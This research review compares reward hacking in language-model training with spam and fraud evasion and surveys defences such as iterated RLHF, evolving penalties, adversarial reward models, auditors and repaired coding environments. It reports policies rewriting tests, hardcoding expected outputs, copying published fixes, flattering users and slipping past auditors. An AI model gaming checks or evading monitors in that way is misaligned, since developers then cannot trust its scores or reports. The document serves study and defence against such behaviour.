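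RAD doesn't have to wait for labels, but it needs a realistic list of what attackers can do. Such a list is most plausible where attackers have few options, as with the malicious PDFs that needed certain features to work. It is harder to write for spam, because a spammer can add new words, move text into pictures or use another trick that the defender's software doesn't record.

The sensitivity of real attackers is harder to judge, because none of these papers estimated it from attackers' behaviour. Some spammers clearly reacted strongly and gave up character encoding once filters could detect it, while others kept advertising Viagra openly for years. The measured rotation of spam tricks looks like the swings that strong reactions would produce, but spammers could have changed tricks for other reasons.

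The original theory of performative prediction also assumes that attackers have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, in this theory, the data respond to each model as if it were the first ever deployed, so the same detector always produces the same data. Real attackers keep their old tools and acquire new ones, such as language models, so a mail provider that put its 2007 filter back into service would not get the same spam it got in 2007.

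## What has happened when rewards were refreshed during training?

When Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in 2022, each of their proxy reward models stayed fixed while a policy trained against it. In the same year, Bai and colleagues tried refreshing the reward in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF). They repeatedly collected new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy from the same original model. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the aim was to make the reward model more reliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in its training data. Other developers adopted the method, but it remained unclear whether it cured overoptimisation, postponed it or replaced one form of it with another.

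### Collecting new preferences in every round

Wolf and colleagues tested this with small models, so that they could repeat the whole process many times. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. Each run had four rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
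2. The gold reward model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on these choices.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score dropped steeply and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even beyond that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

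They compared several ways of using the older preferences. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, and training it only on the latest 1,000 worked worst. But by the fourth round, the models trained on all the preferences had four times as much data. A third version kept the training set at its original size by sampling equally from every round, and it did only slightly better than using the latest preferences alone. The benefit of keeping old data therefore came mostly from the larger training set. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimise.

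Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these did much better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest each worked almost as well as keeping all the data, though running several reward models at once takes more memory and computing time.

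The policy's starting point mattered most when a round had gone badly. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had by then trained on fresh preferences. Policies that restarted improved in every round when the data was chosen the same way.

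Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same answer each time, so there are few other answers to reinforce, even if the new reward would favour them. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing weights. Results improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised runs still didn't recover. Restarting avoids the problem but discards anything useful the policy had learned, which limits how much it can improve over several rounds.

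The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies to repeated retraining only when a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues argue that reward models generally don't meet this condition. For example, if two styles of answer score 2.00 and 2.01, a shift of 0.02 in the reward can reverse which one the policy learns to produce. Repeated retraining may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

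Retraining was easier in this experiment than it would be with real raters, because the gold reward model gave consistent labels immediately. The same model was also used to measure the policy's final quality. If it overrated long answers, for instance, the reward models would learn to overrate them too, and the policy's long answers would count as an improvement.

### Rubrics that change during training

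Some developers use a rubric instead of a reward model, or alongside one. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and an AI judge checks each answer against it. A fixed rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a policy can learn bad habits that aren't on the list. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a rubric that grows during training. In their method, Dynalize, a reward model still measures how good an answer is, and the rubric lists only faults:

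reward at step t = r(x, y) − λ × Σ hⱼ(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The sum runs over the penalties on the list at step t, and hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds fault j in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so an answer with two faults loses one point. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raters should prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and two faults would cancel that lead.

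Every five training steps, the system updates the list as follows:

1. A large language model reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores.
2. It looks for faults in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, because those are the ones that training reinforces.
3. It can add one new penalty, provided that the fault appears in answers to at least two prompts and that no existing penalty covers it.
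4. The system removes a penalty if none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

The updates run in the background, so training doesn't have to stop for them.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks where no program can check the answer. In the first, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation, with a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The policy had 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps. They measured true quality with outside benchmarks, which score counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

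| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties ended with higher reward but lower quality. The penalties raised both the best score and the final one, though quality still fell a little after its peak.

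Many of the faults were harmless in a single answer and became a problem only when repeated. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so this repetition is hard for it to detect.

Baldo and colleagues therefore tested whether longer conversations alone would solve the problem. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one in light of the earlier ones. The reward still rose while the benchmark score fell. As before, adding penalties kept the benchmark score high.

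The patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, although the reward model never scored that text. In story writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Developers often read a model's reasoning to check for misbehaviour, so a reward that distorts it could make hacking harder to detect.

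The method can penalise a fault only after it has appeared in several answers, by which time the policy has begun to learn it. The method can also drop penalties that are still needed. In story writing, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to add a revised version at step 45. RAD's guarantee depends on keeping all the old attacks for much the same reason. Keeping every penalty would take little memory, but a judge checking a longer list might make more mistakes.

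The language model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark answers, which could have biased the scores towards the policy trained on its advice. When two other models regraded the counselling conversations, the gaps near the end of training were 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 in the original grading, so bias specific to the original grader is unlikely to explain the result. But the graders and the simulated patients were all language models, which may share some biases, and the counselling result comes from only one run with penalties and one without.

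### Retraining a reward model on the exploits it missed

A list of known exploits should also help repair the reward model itself, and Baldo and colleagues tested this on the counselling task. They built new preference pairs from answers that the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected answer responded to the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added the roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

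On the usual test set, the new reward model chose the preferred answer 78.61% of the time, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a fresh policy trained against the new model, its benchmark score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with the old model.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that the policy found new ways to exploit the repaired reward model, but the retraining also left some of the known exploits in place. Their paper describes the new faults as mostly different from the old ones, yet at least six of the 15 faults found with the new reward model closely repeat earlier ones, such as asking several questions at once or restating what the patient has just said.

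One of the new faults was answering with a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Many of the earlier penalties were for padding, so the reward model may have learned from the new pairs that shorter answers are better in general. The retrained spam filter that blocked a colleague's message about an agenda had a similar side effect.

How the researchers labelled the pairs may explain part of the failure. The judge's output determined which answers counted as faulty, and the old reward model's scores determined which of the rest counted as good. No person compared the answers. If the policy had also learned to flatter patients and no penalty covered flattery, flattering answers would often have scored in the top quarter, and the new pairs would have presented them as good counselling. The new reward model would then have learned the old one's undiscovered mistakes, much as DroidEvolver trained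 on its own wrong labels.

The nearly unchanged test accuracy is a poor measure of the repair. The test set contains ordinary pairs of answers, and a reward model can rank those as well as before while still overrating the unusual answers that a policy finds after long training. For the same reason, high test accuracy before training gives little assurance that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

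### Looking for exploits before the policy finds them

Baldo and colleagues waited for the policy to reveal a reward model's weaknesses. The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, searches for them in advance by training a separate policy as an attacker. It needs two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, and gives the attacker this reward:

attacker's reward = R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold

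The threshold is the average R₁ score of the original policy's answers to the same prompt. The attacker gets a much lower reward for answers that score below it. The experiments set λ between 8 and 12. When λ is 10, a good answer that scores 2 with both reward models gives the attacker a reward of −18, while gibberish that scores 2 with R₁ and −1 with R₂ gives it 12. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that score high with R₁ and very low with R₂.

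The researchers attacked three of the best-performing reward models of the time and found a different weakness in each. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of long texts, and the 340-billion-parameter model scored answers without punctuation too highly. When people compared these answers with ordinary ones, they agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

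To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its original training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and the attacker's answer marked as rejected. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. A policy trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model.

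This counts as an increase in the attacker's effort, though the policy's best score rose only slightly in the test with a gold reward model. So the repair mainly let developers train for longer before they had to stop, and it used about three times as much computation as the standard process. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar.

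Adv-RM delayed overoptimisation, while the new counselling reward model seems to have been hacked much as the old one was. The labels may explain some of the difference. Adv-RM took its preferred answers from the original policy, which had not yet trained against the reward model, while Baldo and colleagues took theirs from a policy that had already begun to exploit it. Adv-RM's rejected answers were also obviously bad, so few of its labels can have been wrong. The counselling faults were matters of style, on which experts might disagree.

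The search finds an exploit only if the two reward models disagree about it. If both were trained on the preferences of people who like being agreed with, both will overrate flattery, and the search will miss it.

#### A second detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a second detector, the Auditor. The Auditor doesn't read the answer's text or its score. It takes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes the score, and estimates the probability A that the answer is good rather than an exploit. The Hacker, a policy trained as an attacker, tries to get high scores without alerting it:

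Hacker's reward = R(x, y) + λ × log A(x, y)

The second term is close to zero when A is close to 1, and becomes a large negative number when the Auditor flags an answer as suspicious. A further penalty keeps the Hacker close to its starting model. The Hacker and the Auditor take turns training. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers mixed with older ones that still fool it, so that it doesn't forget earlier exploits.

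After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

gated reward = R(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. For high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave an average A of 0.89 to good ones and 0.21 to exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with the first value would keep 79% of its reward and one with the second only 4%.

The researchers tested three kinds of hacking. The policy could give up a correct answer when the user disagreed, write summaries that were too long, or cheat on coding tests, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

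| Reward used in training | Gives in to the user | Length of summary, in tokens | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

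The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both methods learned from the Hacker's answers. Retraining the reward model on those answers reduced hacking, but adding the Auditor reduced it further and did less damage to good answers. On the first task, the policy's helpfulness score was 78.6 with the Auditor, 79.2 with the ordinary reward model and 70.4 with the retrained one. Cheating on coding tests was still almost five times as common as in the starting model.

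The researchers attribute the Auditor's advantage to its checking every answer throughout training, whereas they call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But a retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor is frozen too, so it doesn't adapt to the new policy either. Its advantage more likely comes from having a separate task. The reward model has to reduce everything about an answer to one number, and good answers and exploits often get the same number even when the underlying activations differ. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a second detector that uses different information, but it doesn't test whether updating that detector during training would help.

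Exploits also spread from one task to another. A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. The Auditor's detection skill spread less evenly. Auditors trained on flattery or on length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from coding gave at most 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who refreshes the reward on one task can't assume the update protects the others.

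An Auditor is also hard to combine with a refreshed reward model, because it depends on one reward model's activations and retraining changes what those activations mean. The developers would probably have to train a new Auditor after each update.

### Repairing tests and environments

When coding tests supply the reward, developers can't retrain them on new examples, but they can correct the tests and close off ways of passing them without doing the task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology company Xiaomi on two of its models, the larger with about a trillion parameters, describes how the company's LLM-Core team did this for a training run in which the policy made about 25,000 attempts at tasks per step.

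In many of the coding tasks, the policy had to fix a known bug in an old version of public software. The most common hack was to find the published fix. In one case, the policy installed a newer version of the program, read the corrected code and copied it. In others, it downloaded the corrected file or looked up the discussion where the original programmers had solved the problem. The copied fix passed the tests, so the policy earned the full reward.

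The team first checked whether the tests rewarded the right solutions. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, tried each task four times. Another agent read the attempts, judged independently which were correct and compared its verdicts with the rewards. The team used the disagreements to find tasks to review. If a wrong solution had passed, the tests were probably incomplete, and if a correct one had failed, they were probably too strict. Detectors make the same two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. For office tasks, which the team scored partly with rubrics, an agent compared verdicts and attempts in a similar way and rewrote criteria that were too strict or too lenient.

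The team then removed the published solutions by deleting later versions of the code, build logs and other leftover files, and blocked most of the internet sources that might contain a repair. Next, it had a "hack agent" look for remaining ways to cheat. The agent started from exploits seen in early experiments and found many that the team had not seen in training. The team closed these gaps and reran the agent, which found more, and repeated the process until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any environment.

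This resembles Adv-RM's rounds of attack and repair and has the same limit, since it can only show that a particular attacker can find no more exploits. Training also raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6, so by the end the policy may have been capable of exploits that the hack agent could not find. That is a good reason to repeat the search with newer versions of the policy.

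#### What an audit can measure

Xiaomi's team also regularly audited the policy's attempts for reward hacking while training continued. An audit of this kind gives a rate of detected hacking, which can be very different from the true rate:

share flagged = true rate × share of hacks caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose an audit flags 2% of attempts as hacks. If it catches every hack and gives no false alarms, the true rate is 2%. If it gives no false alarms but catches only a quarter of the hacks, the true rate is 8%. At 25,000 attempts per step, that leaves about 1,500 hacks undetected in each step. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, there may be no hacking.

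A fall in the detected rate is also hard to interpret. If developers fix every exploit the audit finds, only the ones it misses can remain, so the detected rate will fall even if the true rate stays the same. Malware research has a similar problem with its VirusTotal labels.

Developers can estimate how much an audit misses by planting known hacks among the attempts and counting how many it flags. They can also have people examine a random sample of the attempts it passed. Planted hacks measure only how well the audit detects known hacks, so the random sample is more informative about new ones. But if 1% of the passed attempts contain hacks, people would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

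### How the designs differ

The experiments differ in four choices that could affect whether a refreshed reward keeps pace with the policy.

| Method | Who supplies the new labels | What it keeps | Does the policy restart? | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gold reward model | All past preferences | Yes, every round | The same gold reward model |
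| Baldo and colleagues, penalties | Language models | Penalties that the policy still triggers | No | Benchmarks graded by language models |
| Baldo and colleagues, retraining | Judge and old reward model | All original and new pairs | Yes, once | The same counselling benchmark |
| Adv-RM | Disagreement between two reward models | All original and attack pairs | Trains only after the repairs | Gold reward model or AI judges |
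| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A rule based on the reward model's scores and activations | Old exploits that still fool the Auditor | Trains only after the contest | Held-out code tests, reference answers and AI judges |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Hack agent and auditing agents | Repairs to tests and environments | No | Coding and other benchmarks |

People didn't supply the new labels in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how well a refresh would work with raters who disagree, get tired or need weeks to label enough answers. Using models as labellers also makes it more likely that the labels and the reward contain the same mistakes, which retraining can't correct.

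The evidence favours keeping old exploits. In the experiments with the Auditor, reducing the store of old answers from 1,000 to 250 raised the rate of cheating on coding tests from 18.4% to 25.0% and the rate of giving in to users from 36.4% to 40.7%. Increasing the store from 1,000 to 2,000 made almost no difference. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping everything, although most of that benefit came from having more data.

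Only Wolf and colleagues directly compared restarting the policy with continuing it. Developers can restart a policy because they keep a copy of the original model, but they couldn't reset a spammer this way. Baldo and colleagues got good results without restarting, perhaps because they updated the penalties every five steps, before most habits had spread far. Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for 6,000 steps between updates, long enough to lose much of their variety. If this explanation is right, developers who refresh the reward often enough may not need to restart, but nobody has varied both the frequency of updates and the starting point in the same experiment.

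The same policy can look better or worse depending on who judges it. In the Adv-RM experiments, people judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, while two AI judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged 71% and 24% successful. Requiring the AI judges to prefer the same answer again with the order reversed lowered their figures somewhat. Even so, a developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought that the reward model resisted most of the attacks.

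## How does a policy in training differ from a spammer or a fraudster?

A mail provider can see and block the messages a spammer sends, but it can't read his drafts, make him stop or erase what he has learned. A developer can read everything a policy writes, stop its training and restore an earlier version, because the policy runs on the developer's own computers. But the developer also gives the policy a score for everything it produces, which a mail provider would not do for a spammer.

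### What the developer controls

Every output of a policy in training passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can store it with its score. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, logged more than 19 million attempts at coding problems from 325 training runs and labelled each as correct, a hack or neither. The spam archive that Guerra and colleagues studied held only messages that spammers chose to send, so it couldn't show which versions they had tried and dropped.

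Logging gives the developer an advantage only against hacks that someone can recognise. Deng and colleagues knew which loopholes their coding environments contained, so a program could find the hacks. If a policy discovers an unexpected loophole, the log contains the evidence, but nobody knows what to search for.

The developer can also stop training at any moment and return to an earlier copy of the policy. A policy restarted from the original model loses everything it learned about the old reward, whereas a spammer blocked by a filter keeps his word lists and software. Performative prediction assumes that the data depend only on the detector now in use, and a restarted policy fits that assumption better than real attackers do.

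Restarting training also favours the developer, but it doesn't close a loophole. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds, and found that hacking took over at different times in different runs. If the reward stays the same, a new policy can find the same hack, perhaps sooner than the last one did.

Developers can also penalise a policy for diverging from its starting model. This KL penalty works like the attacker's penalty for disguise in Dalvi and colleagues' game, except that the developer chooses its size.

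A small penalty may do very little. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on coding problems with a penalty weight β of 0.001. The models could rewrite the tests that checked their programs, and a successful hack earned 3 points more than an honest failure. After training, they hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of the problems in a separate test set.

With a weight of 0.001, the KL penalty in the policy's objective would cancel a 3-point gain in reward only at a KL divergence of 3,000. The training method rescales rewards, so 3,000 is only a rough guide, but Wolf and colleagues' policies were already producing bad answers at about 200. A larger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have slowed honest learning, and these experiments don't show which effect would have been greater.

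### Feedback on every attempt

A spammer has to find out for himself whether a message got through. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that much academic research on evasion neglects this step because it assumes that attackers can query a detector as often as they like. They reviewed four documented cases of evasion or of weaknesses that would have allowed it, and in each, someone had found a way to get unlimited feedback.

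One case involved Proofpoint, an email security company whose filter attached its scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. Security researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of it. They could then study the copy and design messages that would get past the original.

A policy in training constantly receives exact scores. This matters because, as *Blacklight* (2020) explains, the number of queries an attack needs depends on how much the detector reveals. Some attacks use the detector's confidence scores, while others have only its final verdicts.

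Probing is also easy to notice. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image classifier by changing pictures slightly until it misclassified them. Without access to the classifier's internal workings, they needed an average of 72 queries to fool a version already trained on attacks. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was nearly identical to one of them. The monitor caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials.

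An attacker can hide from such a monitor by sending unrelated pictures between his real queries, but this takes time and may cost money. If the monitor still catches him, the service can block him or limit how many queries he sends.

A policy trains by making repeated attempts. In Deng and colleagues' usual set-up, the policy made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step and received 256 scores. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed 3,083 test messages to find his first good words against naive Bayes. A policy in that set-up makes as many attempts in about 12 steps, and the average run in Deng and colleagues' data had about 59,000 attempts.

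This difference strongly favours the policy. Security teams can slow attackers by hiding scores and limiting queries, but a developer who did the same would also slow the policy's learning of the intended task.

### What a failed attempt costs

An attacker can lose valuable resources when an attempt fails. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) points out that a query the system flags can trigger further security measures, while one that looks harmless has little consequence for the attacker. A spammer may lose an account or an IP address, and a fraudster may lose a stolen card.

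A policy has no money, accounts or cards to lose. The developer pays for the failures, at an average of about 49 GPU-hours per run for the larger of Deng and colleagues' two models, which had 4 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.)

Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring behaviour rarer, so a hack that usually fails may disappear before the policy produces a version that works.

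Difficulty can also deter hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers had five language models play the word game Wordle on a computer that also contained the answer. They hid the answer at six levels of difficulty, from an easily found file to an encrypted one buried among many folders. The harder the answer was to find, the less often the models cheated. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

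Effort therefore limited cheating much as a financial cost would, even though the models spent no money. But the experiment measured how often existing models cheated, and did not reward them for cheating over a long training run. A policy rewarded that way might learn to search more persistently. Having no financial costs gives a policy an advantage over a spammer or fraudster, but a smaller one than it would have if effort had no effect on it.

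### Graded scores and thresholds

A spammer can stop disguising a message once its score is below the filter's threshold, but a policy trained against a reward model has no such stopping point, because an answer that scores 2.1 gets more reward than one that scores 2.0. This helps explain why policies take habits to extremes. One policy, for example, put "galactic" in nearly every story. A graded score can also guide a policy while all its answers are still bad, because it distinguishes the slightly better ones from the rest.

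Graded rewards may be easier to hack for these reasons. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the related claim that sparse rewards, which score only the final result, are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom", but it reports no test of this.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did test it on coding problems. Their policy could overwrite the tests, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. In one version, a program earned the correctness reward only if it passed every test, and in the other it earned part of that reward for each test it passed.

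Hacking took over slightly later with the graded reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hacking took longer to spread, though the first hack appeared no later. Wong and colleagues think this was because partly correct programs also earned some reward, so early hacks stood out less.

The experiment is a poor guide to reward models because a policy either overwrites the tests successfully or doesn't, so intermediate scores can't lead it there gradually. They should help a policy more with hacks it can reach in small steps, such as increasingly long or flattering answers. This experiment doesn't confirm the theoretical claim that graded scores favour the policy.

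### How quickly hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of the policy's attempts are hacks. They studied two loopholes, one that let the policy write its own tests and another that let it write the expected answers to the examples directly into its program.

The onset depended on more than how often the model hacked before training. One model that had hacked more often than another before training reached onset later. Onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, probably because a rare hack was then more likely to occur and earn a reward.

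Hacking also began earlier when training started with the easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It then repeats three operations:

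1. It draws a set of attempts at the current step's problems according to these probabilities.
2. It calculates how each attempt's reward compares with the average for the same problem.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for that problem and for others, using effects it has learned from real training runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because none of its runs reached onset. On the other seven, the average error was 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five-run estimate.

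They also used the simulator to choose new orders for the training problems. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. A developer who stopped training just before onset could therefore train for almost twice as long.

This gives the developer an advantage, since a mail provider can't predict a spammer's next campaign by testing a smaller version of the spammer. But SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a way to detect the hacks. Onset is also a late warning sign, because by then half of the attempts are already hacks.

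#### The retreat and the rebound

Hacking doesn't always increase steadily. Wu and Tang found the same three phases in both of their models, with each of five random seeds:

- For about the first 10 steps, the policy often rewrote the tests, but its own programs couldn't pass the new ones.
- From about step 10 to step 25, it mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. It seldom succeeded, because the problems were too hard for it.
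- After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that always passed. This soon dominated training.

Spammers also drop tricks and return to them later. They may do so because a filter has changed, but Wu and Tang didn't change the reward or repair the tests. Anyone watching the run at step 20 could have thought the problem had gone away on its own.

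Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of honest reward. They used a training method that judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The policy shifts towards attempts with a positive advantage, and more strongly when the advantage is larger. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a success, whether honest or a hack, earns 3.5 points while a failure earns 0.5. If one attempt is a successful hack and the other 15 fail, the hack has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts are honest successes, the hack and the honest solutions each have an advantage of only about 0.9.

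Two further experiments support this explanation. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to training, and the lower the limit, the sooner the rebound came.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating likewise began in two models when the true reward stopped rising, and in two others when it fell. The fall is weaker evidence, because a policy that starts cheating will solve fewer problems honestly, which itself lowers the true reward.

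#### Steps and hours

Each step in Deng and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about four minutes. Wu and Tang's models were of similar size and also made 256 attempts per step. At the same speed, the rebound in their runs would have begun after about an hour and a half, and a run of 400 steps would take roughly a day.

Hotmail's spammers took up to a week to adapt to a new technique, while engineers could retrain the filter in an hour. A small policy, by contrast, changes much faster than people can label its outputs. If its labels took 45 days to arrive, like the chargebacks in the earlier example, it could go through about 17,000 training steps in the meantime. Larger models usually take longer per step, so they would complete fewer steps in that time.

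The number of training steps between updates matters more than the number of hours, although the time scale in hours seems to favour the policy. A developer can pause training while raters work, and the policy learns nothing in the meantime, whereas a spammer keeps sending mail while the provider collects labels. The developer also decides how many steps pass between updates. A refresh every 2,000 steps, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, would never have happened in Wu and Tang's runs, which lasted only 200 steps.

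### Who finds out the truth

Many frauds come to light because someone loses money. A cardholder who finds an unfamiliar payment has a reason to dispute it, even if the fraud fooled the detector or an investigator. The chargeback may come late, but it doesn't depend on their earlier judgement.

A rater may never learn that a policy's answer fooled them. Suppose an assistant gives a confident but wrong explanation of a tax rule, and the rater prefers it to a hesitant but correct one. The rater then moves on to the next pair. Nobody acts on the advice, so the mistake never shows up in a tax bill.

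More labels won't help if most raters make the same error. If 70% prefer the wrong explanation, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 0.85 points higher than the right one. A thousand more raters would make the estimate of this gap more precise, and the reward model would learn the mistake more reliably.

It therefore matters whether a developer can check the reward against a later outcome. A developer can find out whether a forecast came true or a program kept working after release. For a short story or a counsellor's single reply, the only check may be people's opinions. Coding tests are somewhere in between, since they run the program but check only some of what it should do.

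Fraud is a good comparison for rewards that can be checked against an outcome. The outcomes may arrive after the policy's behavior has changed, just as chargebacks arrive after a fraud tactic has ended, although the developer can pause training and wait for them. The policy must also be unable to alter the outcomes, because a test result is no longer independent evidence if the policy can rewrite the test.

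For rewards that rest on judgement alone, a closer match is malware that no antivirus program flags. A detector that catches such malware appears to have made a mistake. Similarly, if an answer fools raters but the reward model gives it a low score, the model will appear to be wrong, and retraining will "correct" the score. For this kind of reward, the difference in truth labels favours the policy.

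### What a corrected reward changes

A spammer wants to sell something, and the filter is only an obstacle. Even a perfect filter wouldn't make him want to send useful mail. If a filter blocks one version of his advertisement, he still has the same reason to find another that gets through.

Unlike a spammer or a fraudster, a policy may have no aim outside training. The reward changes its behaviour, so a developer who corrects the reward so that it no longer favours a hack removes what was reinforcing the hack. If honest work now gets a higher reward, further training should move the policy towards it. This gives the developer an advantage over security teams, which have no comparable way to change what attackers want.

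Wu and Tang's results fit this account. When the policies' first hacks failed, the policies shifted towards honest attempts within about ten steps, and one model continued to solve problems honestly if they were easy enough. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training also improved answers.

But a corrected reward moves the policy towards whatever earns more under the new scoring, which may be another hack. Deng and colleagues note that penalising the hacking developers detect can also favour hacking they miss.

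A policy may also keep old habits after the reward that produced them is gone, as Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies did. So its lack of an outside motive helps most if the developer corrects the reward early or restarts the policy.

### The dispute over vulnerable reward models

Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, started a debate about how much these weaknesses matter. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), they warned that a model in training would exploit the weaknesses of any helper model that scored it.

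A critic replied that this makes training less efficient but need not make it fail. He had in mind training in which people keep judging the policy's latest outputs:

1. The policy finds a weakness in the reward model and begins to exploit it.
2. The resulting outputs appear among those that people judge.
3. If they aren't fooled, their judgements correct the reward model.
4. Training continues until the policy finds another weakness.

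On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, not every possible output. Each update from human feedback allows a little more optimisation, and a KL penalty helps by keeping the policy close to outputs that people have already judged. The critic thought the method already worked well in practice and that larger models would need fewer labels.

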